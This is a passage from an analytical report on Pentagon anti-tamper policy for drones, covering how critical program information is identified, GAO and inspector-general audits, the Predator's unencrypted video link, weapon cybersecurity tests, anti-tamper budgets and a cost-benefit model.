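| Test the protection | Program manager writes the test plan; the executive agent or the service's anti-tamper agent approves it | Independent evaluators |

The milestone decision authority is the senior official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase.

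Engineers identify what is critical by breaking the design down as far as they can and comparing each part with performance thresholds based on where the United States is ahead of other countries. They also search a classified database of what other programs have listed. The radar software is new and goes on the list. The coating goes on as "inherited" from the older aircraft, but the program has to assess it again because the drone may fly in places where the older aircraft never went. The camera stays off the list as long as nobody modifies it. A program may also decide that it has nothing critical, but it must record that decision.

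The risk assessment has three factors. Consequence is the military advantage the United States would lose, plus the time and money needed to regain it. Threat is how much foreign adversaries want the technology and how capable they are of getting it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary gets hold of the weapon, through battlefield loss or export. The Defense Acquisition University tells programs to assume the highest exposure level, that of an exported weapon, unless they have a reason not to. This default is cautious, but it means the exposure rating may not distinguish a drone meant for flights over Iran from one that will rarely leave friendly airspace.

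Because exposure is set that high, the software's protection depends largely on the consequence of losing it, which Woods describes as the criterion for assigning levels. The radar software would presumably rank near the top, because its loss would weaken every drone that used it. If a Navy aircraft has similar software, the two programs must agree on how far to reduce the risk. Otherwise an enemy could take the secret from the aircraft that protected it less well.

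Before applying anti-tamper, officials ask whether the weapon contains algorithms or microelectronics that would benefit from it. A coating is neither, so it can be critical program information and still gain little from anti-tamper. Other rules, such as the Pentagon's separate policy on stealth, have to cover it.

The anti-tamper plan lists the critical items and their protection levels, describes the chosen measures, and explains how evaluators will check them and who will manage the keys. It starts as a concept and becomes an initial and then a final plan as the design matures. Air Force programs must submit it for review before Milestones A, B and C, which begin technology development, full engineering and production. The plan is normally an appendix to the wider program protection plan. Highly secret Air Force programs are exempt from the wider plan but still need an anti-tamper plan.

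At each milestone, the secretary of the Air Force, as executive agent, advises the milestone decision authority in writing on whether the plan is adequate. Instruction 5200.39 does not require the authority to follow this advice, and Woods lists cost, schedule and performance as the factors that drive the authority's decisions. Because this is an Air Force drone, the program manager, the reviewing office and the executive agent all belong to the same service. A Navy drone would arguably get a more independent opinion.

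Anti-tamper measures are tested on real or representative parts, according to AcqNotes' *Testing for Anti-Tamper*, and the test plan supports the decision at Milestone C. Experts also review the final design and send the program a report to help it decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The program can therefore go ahead with a known weakness if the responsible official accepts it.

The service that buys the drone pays for most of the anti-tamper work. The directive requires each service to budget for its own and sets up no central fund for protecting individual weapons. According to AcqNotes, the program manager has to fund the tests. The secretary of the Air Force manages the resources for the executive agent's office and the independent evaluations.

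The program is supposed to revisit its list after upgrades, when commercial technology catches up, and when it knows that an enemy has obtained the technology. After a capture, further protection for the radar software would waste money if the enemy has already read it, but the remaining drones still need that protection if it held. The program may not know whether it held, as was the case with the RQ-170.

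### Foreign buyers

The directive covers government-to-government sales, direct sales by manufacturers, gifts of surplus weapons and joint development programs whenever the weapon contains critical program information. According to Woods, programs identify this information once during development and again after a foreign buyer's formal request, when the Pentagon's technology-release offices and the Departments of State and Commerce can add conditions. These agencies might also restrict an item that the program never listed. Woods gives the example of a type of thermal camera that the United States will not sell to every country, even though it isn't critical program information by default.

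The secretary of the Air Force, as executive agent, has more authority over exported weapons than over American drones, where the role is only advisory. Before a weapon leaves the country, the secretary, the Pentagon's policy office and the service concerned must jointly confirm that it has met its anti-tamper requirements.

The caution is reasonable because a foreign buyer keeps the drone for years, has its own mechanics open it, and may lose it in a war that doesn't involve the United States. The buyer may also want to copy it. If an ally ordered the imaginary drone, the United States could sell it with stronger protection around the radar software, with an older version of the software, or without the software at all. Under Air Force rules, program managers are to plan for this early and record any reasonable probability of foreign sales, presumably because designing a removable radar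 processor is cheaper than redesigning the drone after an order arrives.

Arms sales are also foreign policy decisions, so the officials who approve them answer to different people than those who approve a weapon for American forces. Woods listed this as a separate problem because the two groups use different processes to identify what is critical.

### Commercial drones and rapid programs

Under these rules, a drone that the Pentagon buys unmodified from a commercial catalogue contains no critical program information, so it does not require anti-tamper protection. If the military adds its own targeting software or a secret sensor, that addition can qualify as critical program information even though the rest of the aircraft does not. The drone's price does not affect whether any part of it qualifies.

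The rule is less clear about a drone that a private company designs with its own money but sells mainly to the military. The Defense Acquisition University describes critical program information as normally unique to the Pentagon, but under its test a technique can also be critical if it is unique to American industry. A start-up's swarming software could meet the second description but not the first.

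The directive also expressly covers programs for urgent operational needs, and the Department of the Air Force requires protection plans even for prototypes and demonstrations. Instruction 5000.83 lets engineers tailor the content, timing and scope of protection to a program's complexity, risk and urgency. But an urgent program must still plan its protection as part of the design and tell operators about the remaining risks when they receive the weapon.

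A commander who gets this warning can keep the drone away from enemy territory or fly it without its best sensor. But the warning doesn't protect a drone that has been lost. And in a war like the one with Iran, commanders may have no better-protected drone to send.

### The status of AI models

No known public Pentagon policy names model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) or training data as critical program information. The directive and Instruction 5200.39 mention neither, and the public guidance on identifying critical program information gives no example involving an AI model. The Pentagon does write guidance specifically for AI, including a February 2025 guidebook on testing weapons that use it. The more detailed lists and thresholds for critical program information are not public and may well cover models.

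Weights could qualify under the existing definition, whose examples are explicitly not a complete list. A custom model that recognizes camouflaged vehicles does the same job as the imaginary drone's radar software. Unlike sensor data, weights determine what the drone recognizes and how it responds. A program office might still treat them as data because they are stored as a large file of numbers, but that would be a poor reading of the definition.

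Training data would seldom need anti-tamper protection, because they normally stay on the developer's computers. Woods makes the same distinction for programmable chips. Critical program information can be on the engineer's computer as well as on the chip, but anti-tamper applies only to the chip, which is fielded with the weapon. If the training data consist of old drone footage, they may not count as critical program information, though they could still be classified.

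The commercial exclusion is hardest to apply when a contractor takes a model that anyone can download and retrains it on secret imagery. The public version is an unmodified commercial product, or close to one. The retrained version is modified, even if nearly all of its ability came from the public one. One program manager could reasonably put the whole model on the list, and another could leave it off because the secret part is so small.

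## What two audits found when weapon programs applied the policy

Program managers disagreed about which technologies were critical long before they had to consider AI models. In 2003, four years after the Pentagon adopted its anti-tamper policy, an intelligence official told GAO that two armed services had used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. An enemy who captured the other service's system might have learned the secrets of both. Both systems were eventually protected, but the official said the same thing could happen again.

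The Senate required GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out the policy. GAO published its findings in March 2004 and a follow-up audit in January 2008. The audits are the best public evidence of what happened when program managers tried to follow the policy.

For the 2004 audit, GAO collected data and interviewed officials from 17 weapon programs. Twelve reported having critical technologies, and GAO studied six of the programs in depth. For the 2008 audit, GAO interviewed officials from 14 program offices. Seven were considering or using anti-tamper protection, and the other seven were not on the Pentagon's lists of programs doing so. GAO withheld the programs' names because of classification, so readers can't tell whether any of them was a drone.

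GAO used small, nonrandom samples and did not evaluate whether any program's protection was sufficient. The audits therefore show how managers made decisions and what protection cost, but not how long a captor would have needed to defeat it.

### Disagreement over what is critical

Under the Pentagon's handbook at the time, a technology could count as critical if its compromise would reduce combat effectiveness. Compromising almost any useful part would reduce it slightly, so managers had to judge how large a reduction made a technology critical.

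One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another called the entire system a single critical technology, and the agency identified about 15 within it. A manager with 400 entries can't afford to protect them all, and engineers working from a single entry don't know which chip to coat. The agency's lists were also judgments, and GAO did not check them.

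Two other managers reported no critical technologies. A Pentagon committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told both managers to reconsider and apply protection. But the committee reviewed only those exports, so it would not have caught the same omission in a weapon meant only for American forces. A program office that reported nothing critical did not need its service's anti-tamper representative to agree. By 2008, such an office had to ask for agreement from either its service's anti-tamper office or the Air Force as executive agent.

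A footnote to the 2004 audit describes the case most relevant to captured drones. A manager said a weapon needed no anti-tamper protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, but the policy also covers unclassified technologies. The Pentagon had reported that the technology was a target for reverse engineering, and enemies had probably had chances to recover the weapon, since the program office estimated that 30 of its systems had been lost in military operations. GAO did not say what kind of weapon it was.

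Many managers did not know what help was available. The handbook contained classified information, so the Pentagon sent it only to offices that could store it, and some managers had never heard of it. The Defense Intelligence Agency would assess a system's critical technologies on request, but many of the officials GAO interviewed did not know this.

The disagreements continued in 2008. One Air Force program office had spent two years trying different ways to draw up its list of critical technologies. The Army had set up a research center to help, but Army officials said the center's approach missed some critical technologies. Contractors working for several services asked why one service was protecting a technology that another had not listed.

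The services also used the same terms differently. The executive agent counted all critical technologies as critical program information, while the Army counted only state-of-the-art ones. The Navy used "critical program information" for software and "critical technologies" for hardware. If a drone's radar ran secret software on an older but still sensitive processor, the Army might leave the processor off its list, and the Navy would list the software and the processor under different headings. Merging the two lists would not show whether both services were protecting the same radar.

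### The cost of protection in 2004

Officials from five programs gave GAO figures for cost or delay:

| Program | Cost of protection | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a new receiver | $31 million, a 10 percent rise in total unit cost | The largest buyer might not be able to afford the planned number |
| Program short of money | $56 million more, or 10 percent | The manager was waiting for separate funds before starting |
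| Program with a signed contract | $12.5 million, after a contractor's estimate of $35 million | Protection contributed to a six-month delay |
| Program that might be exported | $87 million for two technologies, half of it for testing | The work might take five years |
| International program | No estimate yet | A 60-day delay so far, waiting for the contractor's estimate |

Most of these cost figures are estimates from people with a stake in the program, and the Pentagon had not systematically collected costs from other programs for comparison. The figures are too few and too varied to average.

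The $31 million figure could also be the increase for either one receiver or the whole purchase. The whole purchase is more likely, because an increase of that size for one receiver would mean it cost about $310 million before protection. Either way, a service with a fixed budget can buy about 9 percent fewer units when the price rises 10 percent.

The $12.5 million contract was far below the contractor's first estimate because the program office did not approve every technique the contractor suggested. GAO did not report which techniques the office rejected. The office may have cut unnecessary techniques, or it may have accepted weaker protection to save money.

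The same contractor estimated that protection might add $3,372 to the price of each unit in later production. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how the cost per unit falls as the number of units grows. If a program buys *n* units, protection costs each one about

$12,500,000 / *n* + $3,372

or roughly $128,000 each for 100 units and $4,600 each for 10,000. The design work has to be paid for once, however many units the program buys. For a small fleet of expensive drones, the cost per aircraft would be high but perhaps still a modest share of the price. For thousands of cheap drones, the design work would cost little per drone, and the recurring cost would matter more. The system in question may have been nothing like a drone, however, and the government had not finished negotiating the unit price.

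Half of the $87 million was for testing. GAO did not explain why testing was so expensive, but evaluators have to try to break the protection, which can destroy costly parts, and engineers have to show that the weapon still works with the protection installed.

### Why late protection costs more

Anti-tamper protection was an added requirement for most programs, and only one that GAO contacted had separate funding for it from Congress. The others had to pay for it out of budgets meant for developing and building the weapon.

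This gave program managers a reason to put protection off. The Pentagon holds them responsible for cost and schedule, and protection immediately adds to the cost and delays the schedule. The benefit comes only if an enemy captures the weapon, perhaps years later, when someone else may be running the program. A manager can understand the threat and still wait for more money, as one did when the program was $56 million short.

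Waiting to add protection usually makes it more expensive. Early in a design, engineers can choose a circuit board with room for a coating, and chips that tolerate the heat the coating traps. Once the design is finished, adding the coating may require them to design a new board and repeat tests that the old one had passed. Once production has started, workers may also have to reopen finished units.

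GAO found that several programs with large cost increases or delays were already in development or beyond it when they first tried to add protection. It did not compare them with similar programs that had started early, so its findings don't show how much starting late added to costs and schedules. But GAO had seen the same pattern with other requirements added late, and Pentagon officials agreed that starting early was cheaper.

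Coatings made systems malfunction in two of the programs. In one, the team applying the coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system, and nobody discovered the problem until just before production. The program got a temporary waiver to test the system without the coating. In the other, which used a general-purpose coating, a national laboratory's attempt to fix the problem melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating and other protections that worked.

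A third program needed an advanced technique for miniaturized parts. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002, but by the time of the audit the date had slipped to 2006. In the meantime, the Pentagon let the program rely on American personnel to lock the system in a guarded room when it was abroad. This would not protect a drone that came down in enemy territory, and Pentagon officials admitted that it could be less reliable than anti-tamper protection.

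Guidelines from 2000 also exempted programs past the design phase from anti-tamper protection unless the official who approved a program's progress decided otherwise. One program had just received approval to begin development when the policy came out. Its officials thought the policy had come too late for them, so they obtained an interim waiver and planned to add protection only if the weapon was approved for export. The $87 million program, which may have been the same one, had a similar plan.

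If only exported weapons are protected, an enemy can still capture the unprotected version from American forces. Protecting only exports does make some sense, because a foreign buyer has years to take a weapon apart.

### A small office in charge

In 2004 the executive agent had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year for policy and for research into protection techniques. One program's $56 million shortfall was about seven times that annual budget. The services' anti-tamper representatives had other duties.

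The office did not know which programs had identified critical technologies or protected them. The Pentagon had tried to find out in 2001, but some programs did not supply data and nobody checked what the others sent. The executive agent had no plans to update the information.

In its reply to GAO, the Pentagon agreed that anti-tamper requirements were outpacing resources. It wrote that the executive agent's funding was "sufficient only to provide the most basic research, development, and implementation" of the policy. This is consistent with what GAO heard from the programs, though departments often ask for more money.

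By 2008 the executive agent had four staff, which was still very few for a policy covering every major American weapon.

### What had changed by 2008

The Pentagon had made it easier to learn about anti-tamper. Program managers now had a website, an online course, a guidebook with a checklist, and a searchable spreadsheet of critical technologies. The spreadsheet was of limited use because it drew on a Pentagon technology list that GAO had found largely out of date in 2006. The Pentagon had also paid Sandia National Laboratories to study how well anti-tamper techniques work in general.

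The Navy was building a database of what programs across the Pentagon had listed as critical, which might have exposed the inconsistencies between them. The Army contributed to it, but the Missile Defense Agency did not, because its information was too highly classified for the database. Although the Air Force was responsible for anti-tamper across the department, it did not contribute either, because some of its commands had not agreed to take part.

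Managers also had trouble finding out how serious the threat was. One program office received several intelligence assessments, some of which contradicted each other. A service's anti-tamper representative said that such assessments typically disagreed about how well foreign countries could reverse-engineer American technology. Relying on the wrong assessment means either protecting the weapon too little or spending too much on protection. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that prepared these assessments could not complete any for about six months in 2006. One program office waited six to nine months for its assessment.

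Even when managers knew the threat, four of the five programs that had experience deciding how much protection was enough found the decision difficult. One official said the protection chosen for a critical technology might not prevent reverse engineering.

Officials in another program assumed that they could satisfy the anti-tamper policy by following the hundreds of National Security Agency rules for information assurance. Those rules protect information and the systems that handle it. Some overlap with anti-tamper measures, but Pentagon officials told GAO that following the rules does not guarantee enough anti-tamper protection. For example, a login system that keeps strangers out of a working computer doesn't stop a laboratory from removing the memory chips.

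### The recommendation the Pentagon rejected

In 2008 the anti-tamper policy still consisted mainly of memorandums, with brief mentions in broader guidance. One service's anti-tamper representative said program managers might disregard the memorandums because they were so general. Some officials said senior reviewers did not always ask about anti-tamper when they examined a program.

GAO recommended that the under secretary in charge of buying weapons issue, or help develop, instructions for the whole department. The instructions would explain how to carry out the policy and define "critical program information" and "critical technologies".

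The Pentagon rejected this recommendation, mainly because it considered the work another office's job and already under way. The under secretary for intelligence was responsible for the rules on protecting critical program information and was updating them. The Pentagon planned to add an anti-tamper section to a manual afterwards.

GAO was dissatisfied because the Pentagon gave no completion date for an update it had begun in 1999. GAO also argued that the under secretary who had issued the anti-tamper memorandums should help write the new rules, and that the Pentagon should consider interim measures if the delays continued. The Pentagon issued the new instruction in July 2008, six months after the audit, but the manual took much longer.

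### How GAO closed its recommendations

GAO made five recommendations in 2004. According to its records, it eventually closed three as implemented because of the July 2008 instruction, which required training, early identification of critical program information, and a database to track that information.

GAO was generous in closing one of these recommendations, which asked the Pentagon to appoint technical experts to compare programs' lists of critical technologies. In its 2003 comments on a draft of the audit, the Pentagon offered to develop a standard identification process instead, which GAO called insufficient without a central review. Yet when GAO closed the recommendation, it cited the database and tracking procedures and did not mention any experts. A database can make disagreements between programs easier to spot, but someone still has to look for them and settle them.

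GAO closed the other two recommendations as not implemented. It had asked the Pentagon to keep monitoring the value of its general-purpose anti-tamper techniques, but the Pentagon funded only one study. It had also asked for an analysis of whether the anti-tamper organization had enough people and money. The Pentagon relied on its normal budget process instead, even though it had told GAO in 2003 that resources were falling short.

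GAO closed both 2008 recommendations as implemented, including the one that the Pentagon had rejected. It closed that one based on a manual that the Pentagon was still writing and expected to finish by October 2013. The other asked for more tools for program managers, and the Pentagon had issued guidelines and created a two-day course. The directive that now governs anti-tamper came in September 2015, more than seven years after GAO had asked for department-wide direction.

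### Later audits

The Pentagon's inspector general then examined how three major programs protected critical program information, in a review that included anti-tamper. The first report, from July 2010, covered WIN-T, an Army communications network. The inspector general released a censored copy in response to a public-records request (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2016).

The inspectors found that WIN-T had an effective process for identifying critical information. But they asked for a standard anti-tamper policy that programs would consider from the start, partly to avoid expensive additions later. GAO had made much the same argument six years earlier. WIN-T did not track what it spent on protection, so the inspectors could not add a cost figure to those from 2004.

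The day after that report, the under secretary for acquisition chose a Navy database, apparently the one GAO had described, to track critical program information across the Pentagon. WIN-T officials worried about the security of the data in such a system. The worry is reasonable, since a complete list of what the Pentagon most wants to protect would be very useful to a spy.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Efforts to Protect Critical Program Information* (2012), the third and last report in the series, covers the EA-18G Growler, a crewed Navy jet that jams enemy radar. The program had an effective process for identifying critical information and anti-tamper needs. It drew a distinction that is just as useful for a drone, between "on board" information, which someone with the aircraft could reverse-engineer, and "off board" information, which they could not.

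The Growler program was less careful about checking that the protections were in place. Its own plan required a survey of whether the contractor was applying them, but nobody had done one, and a program representative blamed a shortage of security staff. Program protection for the Growler and the related F/A-18E/F fighter, which includes more than anti-tamper, cost an estimated $1.7 million a year. According to Inside Defense, the report, which was secret at the time, led the Navy to counsel its program managers on security requirements.

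The 2012 report appears to be the latest public audit that covers anti-tamper in any detail, though later audits cover related subjects. In 2018 GAO examined the cybersecurity of weapons and found that some officials had avoided assessments because they "did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapon systems", as The Intercept (2018) reported. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Space Force's Implementation of Software Assurance* (2024) concerns missile-warning satellites, which an enemy is unlikely to capture.

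No known public audit examines how programs have applied the 2015 directive, and the cost figures from 2004 are still the most detailed available. Newer anti-tamper audits may exist that the public cannot read. GAO's *Restricted Reports* lists some of the agency's work by title only, including reports on drones and nuclear weapons.

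## Whether capture resistance gets less investment than flight performance

The managers in GAO's audits had a reason to put off anti-tamper protection, because it raised their costs immediately while any benefit would come years later. This suggests the broader claim that the Pentagon invests less in limiting what a captor gains from a lost drone than in making the drone fly well, since only flight performance is visible.

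Every test flight shows a drone's range, endurance and payload. If a drone that should stay up for 24 hours lands after 20, everyone at the test range knows, and the program manager has to explain why. Evaluators can test capture resistance by attacking a sample in a laboratory, but few people see their results. The real test comes only after a drone is lost, in an enemy laboratory that keeps its findings secret. If the claim that capture resistance gets less investment is right, managers who run short of money will cut the features they can't demonstrate rather than those they can.

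The internal budgets of several drone programs would best confirm that capture resistance gets less investment, by showing what each program spent on protection and what it cut when money was tight. Requirements documents would also help if they set a minimum range but no minimum time that the drone must resist tampering after capture, but little of either kind of evidence is public.

Even complete budgets would show only whether spending on protection is low, and low spending may still be enough. To show that the Pentagon spends too little, someone would need evidence that moving a million dollars from flight performance to protection would leave the military better off. That requires an estimate of the harm that protection prevents, which outsiders don't have even for the RQ-170.

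### The Predator's open video link

The best-documented case of a known security weakness in American drones involves intercepted radio signals, not a captured aircraft. In December 2009, Gorman, Dreazen and Cole (2009, *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*) reported in The Wall Street Journal that militants in Iraq were recording live video from Predator drones with software that cost $26. A Russian company had made the program, SkyGrabber, to collect music and films from satellite internet traffic. It worked because the Predator sent its video to the ground unencrypted.

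American troops found the first recordings in December 2008, on the laptop of a Shiite militant they had detained. In July 2009 they found more on other laptops, with evidence that several groups were sharing them.

By then, people in the government had known about the weakness for years. CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* traces this knowledge to 1996, when Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, explained that commercial satellite technology would carry Predator video "to anybody who's in that downward receiving beam". He apparently meant this as an advantage. In October 1999, an Air Force major said in a presentation that the Predator was designed to work with unencrypted links, but that he expected newer high-altitude drones to have encryption. The Air Force had hoped one of these, the DarkStar, would replace the Predator, but the Pentagon canceled it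 that year.

In 2002 a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby came across NATO surveillance video. The war in Afghanistan had filled the military's satellites, so the United States was buying commercial channels for other operations, such as peacekeeping in Bosnia, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2002). A 2005 report for the head of the CIA concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had probably downloaded American drone video before the 2003 invasion. One of Saddam's relatives, who had a master's degree in computer science, had been assigned to intercept satellite transmissions.

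Officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff discussed the drones' unsecured video signals in 2004 and 2005. They worried less about Iraqi militants than about Russia or China, which might doctor the video so that a commander saw an empty field where there were tanks. More senior officers largely dismissed the concern because roadside bombs and other dangers seemed more urgent, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*. The Pentagon began securing the signals only in 2009.

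Officials gave several reasons for the delay. Encryption would have raised the Predator's price, held up deliveries and made it harder to share video quickly with allies. The manufacturer used some proprietary communications technology that did not work easily with standard encryption, and many parts of the network on the ground needed upgrades. Gorman and colleagues reported that the Pentagon also assumed local enemies would not know how to exploit the weakness.

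In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin added that video encryption equipment was uncommon in 1995 and might have made the aircraft noticeably heavier and more expensive. The United States also saw no major enemy then. By the time it did, the military had built many ground stations that could receive only unencrypted video. Bellovin rejected the argument that a weak signal sent directly to the ground was safe, because the signal from a drone at 1,500 meters over flat terrain can reach receivers almost 140 kilometers away.

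These explanations fit the original Predator better than its successor. In 2009 the Air Force was buying hundreds of Reapers, which had much the same weakness, at $10 million to $12 million each. The day before the Journal's story appeared, General David Deptula, who oversaw the Air Force's drones, told reporters about a new camera system that would let one drone send at least ten video feeds at once. He also said the military was working on better encryption. The Air Force was adding video feeds before it had secured its existing ones, as the claim about visible performance predicts.

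The military was slow to encrypt its drones' video. In December 2009 an unnamed defense official called the weakness "an old issue that's been addressed", according to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (2009). Yet in October 2012 more than half of the Predators and Reapers still sent their video unencrypted, and the military did not expect to finish encrypting the fleet until 2014, according to *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video*, which summarizes a report in Wired. If that schedule held, the fix came more than five years after the first laptop and about 18 years after Kaminski's briefing.

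### Was leaving it open a mistake?

Schneier argued in *Intercepting Predator Video* that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision". He wrote that managing the keys is much harder than encrypting the signal. Pilots at desks on American bases can handle keys safely, and the Predator's command channel had always been encrypted. But the video went to soldiers of many nationalities, in bad conditions, on many kinds of terminal. If a key failed to arrive, a patrol could lose its view of an ambush, while a militant who picked up a random feed would usually lack the context to use it.

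Security clearances made the problem worse. In Computerwoche's *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks*, a security executive explained that encrypting the video would have required everyone who used it to have a clearance, and some soldiers who needed it had none.

Encrypting the video would have put keys in the terminals, giving the enemy a new reason to capture them, so the military would have had to guard every one. Bellovin noted that under the simplest key schemes, an enemy who captured one ground station could read the video again. Better schemes limit the damage but are harder for soldiers to use.

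Schneier's case is strong for the 1990s but weaker for 2009. The militants had many hours of recordings, and a viewer who sees his own street in a feed needs little context to understand it. A defense official said the interceptions had not harmed troops or compromised missions, but that is hard to know, because a target who fled after seeing himself on screen would look the same as one who had never been there. Schneier admitted in a comment below his essay that he lacked the information for a full analysis.

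He argued more persuasively for a third option, commercial-grade encryption with simple keys, which would have stopped a $26 software program. The National Security Agency offered only encryption designed to defeat Soviet intelligence, with equally strict handling rules. If officials demand the best protection or none, a manager with a tight budget may well choose none, and the same could happen with anti-tamper.

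The Predator case therefore supports only part of the claim. Cost and delay did hold up security improvements while the fleet and its cameras grew. But a hobbyist could see the weakness in 2002, so it can't have gone unfixed only because it was hard to see. Senior officers knew about it and ranked it below other dangers, partly because they underestimated the enemy.

### Weapons that testers could take over

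Cybersecurity is a useful parallel, since a weak password doesn't reduce a drone's range. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests on weapons in development from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major programs. Nearly every weapon that went through operational testing had flaws serious enough to threaten its mission.

The testers mostly used simple methods. A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial software with the default password, which testers could look up online. When one team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for it. In another program, officials had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an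 earlier test, and the testers used the others to take control again.

GAO's explanation for weak cybersecurity in weapons resembles the claim that capture resistance gets less investment than flight performance. The Pentagon gives each weapon a few key performance parameters, which are its most important requirements. They drive the design, and reviewers use them to judge the program. Until 2015, the main policy on requirements did not require programs to include the ability to survive a cyberattack. Many weapons therefore started without any high-level cybersecurity requirement, and their program offices tried to avoid cybersecurity tests because they had no requirement to meet.

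The policy change helped only slowly. Citing a later GAO review, Breaking Defense reported that 25 of 42 major programs still left cybersecurity out of their key performance parameters at the end of 2019. In March 2021, GAO found that some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements or only unclear ones, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. The current anti-tamper directive also dates from 2015, so the cybersecurity record gives reason not to assume that programs follow it.

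The tests covered weapons still in development, whose makers could fix flaws before delivery. One team had only 41 hours, and longer tests would probably have found more flaws. Some program officials objected that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. That objection may hold for a remote attack, but it fails for a captured drone, because the captor has the whole system and can study it for years. One weapon in the tests kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

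Still, weak cybersecurity does not prove weak anti-tamper protection, which involves both hardware and computing. GAO cites a 2013 finding by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, that the Pentagon had taken great care to secure its weapons' hardware but had given less attention to the computing inside them.

### The public budget for anti-tamper

The Pentagon publishes a budget line for the Air Force office that runs anti-tamper policy for all the services. According to *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a page on the federal budget data site HigherGov, the line funds policy work, a library of techniques, laboratory equipment, reviews of programs' plans, and research on new protections.

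The figures below come from that page and from the 2005, 2009, 2011 and 2013 editions of the U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent*.

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 8.5 |
| 2008 | 12.4 |
| 2010 | 45.8 |
| 2012 | 35.2 |
| 2013 | 17.0 |
| 2014 | 25.7 |
| 2018 | 37.3 |
| 2020 | 46.9 |
| 2022 | 50.7 |
| 2024 | 49.3 |
| 2025 | 65.8 (enacted) |
| 2026 | 63.0 (requested) |

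This budget line has grown more than sevenfold since 2004, without adjusting for inflation. It rose most sharply between 2008 and 2010, after GAO's second audit and before Iran captured the RQ-170 in December 2011. The budget fell after the capture; in February 2011 the Air Force planned $30.3 million for 2013, but the April 2013 edition lists $17.0 million for that year. The loss of the RQ-170 did not visibly increase this budget, although the Pentagon could have paid for a response through a classified program.

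The Army has a separate, smaller line, for which it requested $7.5 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Support*.

Drone budgets are much larger. The Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defenses against them for fiscal 2027, including $54.6 billion for one office that had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The military news site Task & Purpose quotes an official who put the sum for unmanned systems at $53.6 billion and said it covers procurement, operation, maintenance and training.

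The $63 million for anti-tamper in 2026 is about 0.12 percent of that $53.6 billion, or $1 for every $850, though the ratio means very little.

The figures are requests for different years, and the anti-tamper line serves missiles, crewed aircraft and all other kinds of weapons. More importantly, programs pay for protection from their own budgets, and GAO's 2004 audit found that a single program could need several times what the central office received. Those costs are somewhere in the $53.6 billion, mixed in with spending on engines, cameras and fuel. If they made up 2 percent of it, they would total about $1.07 billion, or 17 times the central line, and the ratio would count none of that as anti-tamper spending. The true share could just as easily be 0.2 percent.

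More of the spending is hidden in classified programs, which probably include the drones with the most secrets to protect. The Department of War's list of research and development requests for fiscal 2027, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), puts $58.7 billion of its $343.7 billion, or 17 percent, under classified programs.

### The case for spending less

Some secrets become outdated before the weapon does. Huber and Scott wanted more anti-tamper protection, but they questioned spending $10 million to protect a technology for five years if developing the whole weapon cost only $50 million. The same $10 million would be easier to justify if it bought ten years of protection in a larger program. A manager who declines to protect a short-lived secret may have weighed the cost in this way.

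Recovery of an intact advanced drone is also rare. The RQ-170 is the most prominent public example in 15 years, and many of the Reapers lost in 2026 probably reached the ground in pieces or sank. The drones Iran says it captured intact near the Strait of Hormuz seem to be mostly cheap models. But the consequences of a capture matter as well as its likelihood, because a single well-preserved drone can expose a whole fleet.

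Protection also burdens every flight. Suppose a drone burns ten kilograms of fuel an hour. If five kilograms of shielding and sensors replace fuel, the drone loses half an hour in the air each time it flies, for a benefit on perhaps one flight in thousands. Protection also makes maintenance harder, especially if it includes explosives, and both problems will annoy operators long before an enemy sees the drone.

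The best argument against the claim is that flight performance also helps prevent capture. Stealth and altitude make a drone harder to shoot down, and a reliable engine or navigation system keeps it from coming down by accident. It would be wrong to count spending on these features as neglect of capture, because it makes a capture less likely, even though reducing the harm from one is the job of anti-tamper protection.

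The RQ-170 shows a limit of this argument. Its stealth probably helped it survive for years near hostile air defenses, but could not prevent a malfunction. Once the drone was down, the secrets Iran gained included its shape and coating. Spending on stealth therefore makes a capture less likely but more damaging.

### A fleet of 100 drones

As a hypothetical example, suppose the Air Force owns 100 drones of one type, and each has a 1 percent chance over its service life of falling into enemy hands in a condition worth studying. If the captures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent, the same as for 100 missions that each carry a 1 percent risk.

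Protection costs $0.6 million per drone, or $60 million for the fleet, and halves the harm from a compromise. It pays for itself if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. In general, for *n* drones, a cost *c* for each, a chance of capture *p*, and protection that removes a fraction *r* of the harm, the harm *L* from one compromise must satisfy

*L* > *nc* / (*r* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>])

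In the example, that is $60 million divided by 0.5 × 0.63, or about $190 million. A hundred Reapers at $30 million to $50 million each cost $3 billion to $5 billion, so protection would pay for itself if a compromise reduced the fleet's value by roughly 4 to 6 percent of its purchase price.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others:

| Change to the example | Harm at which protection pays |
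|---|---|
| No change | $190 million |
| Chance of capture is 0.1 percent per drone | $1.26 billion |
| Chance of capture is 5 percent per drone | $120 million |
| Protection removes only 10 percent of the harm | $950 million |
| Protection removes 90 percent of the harm | $105 million |
| Protection costs $0.1 million per drone | $32 million |
| The fleet has 1,000 drones | $1.2 billion |

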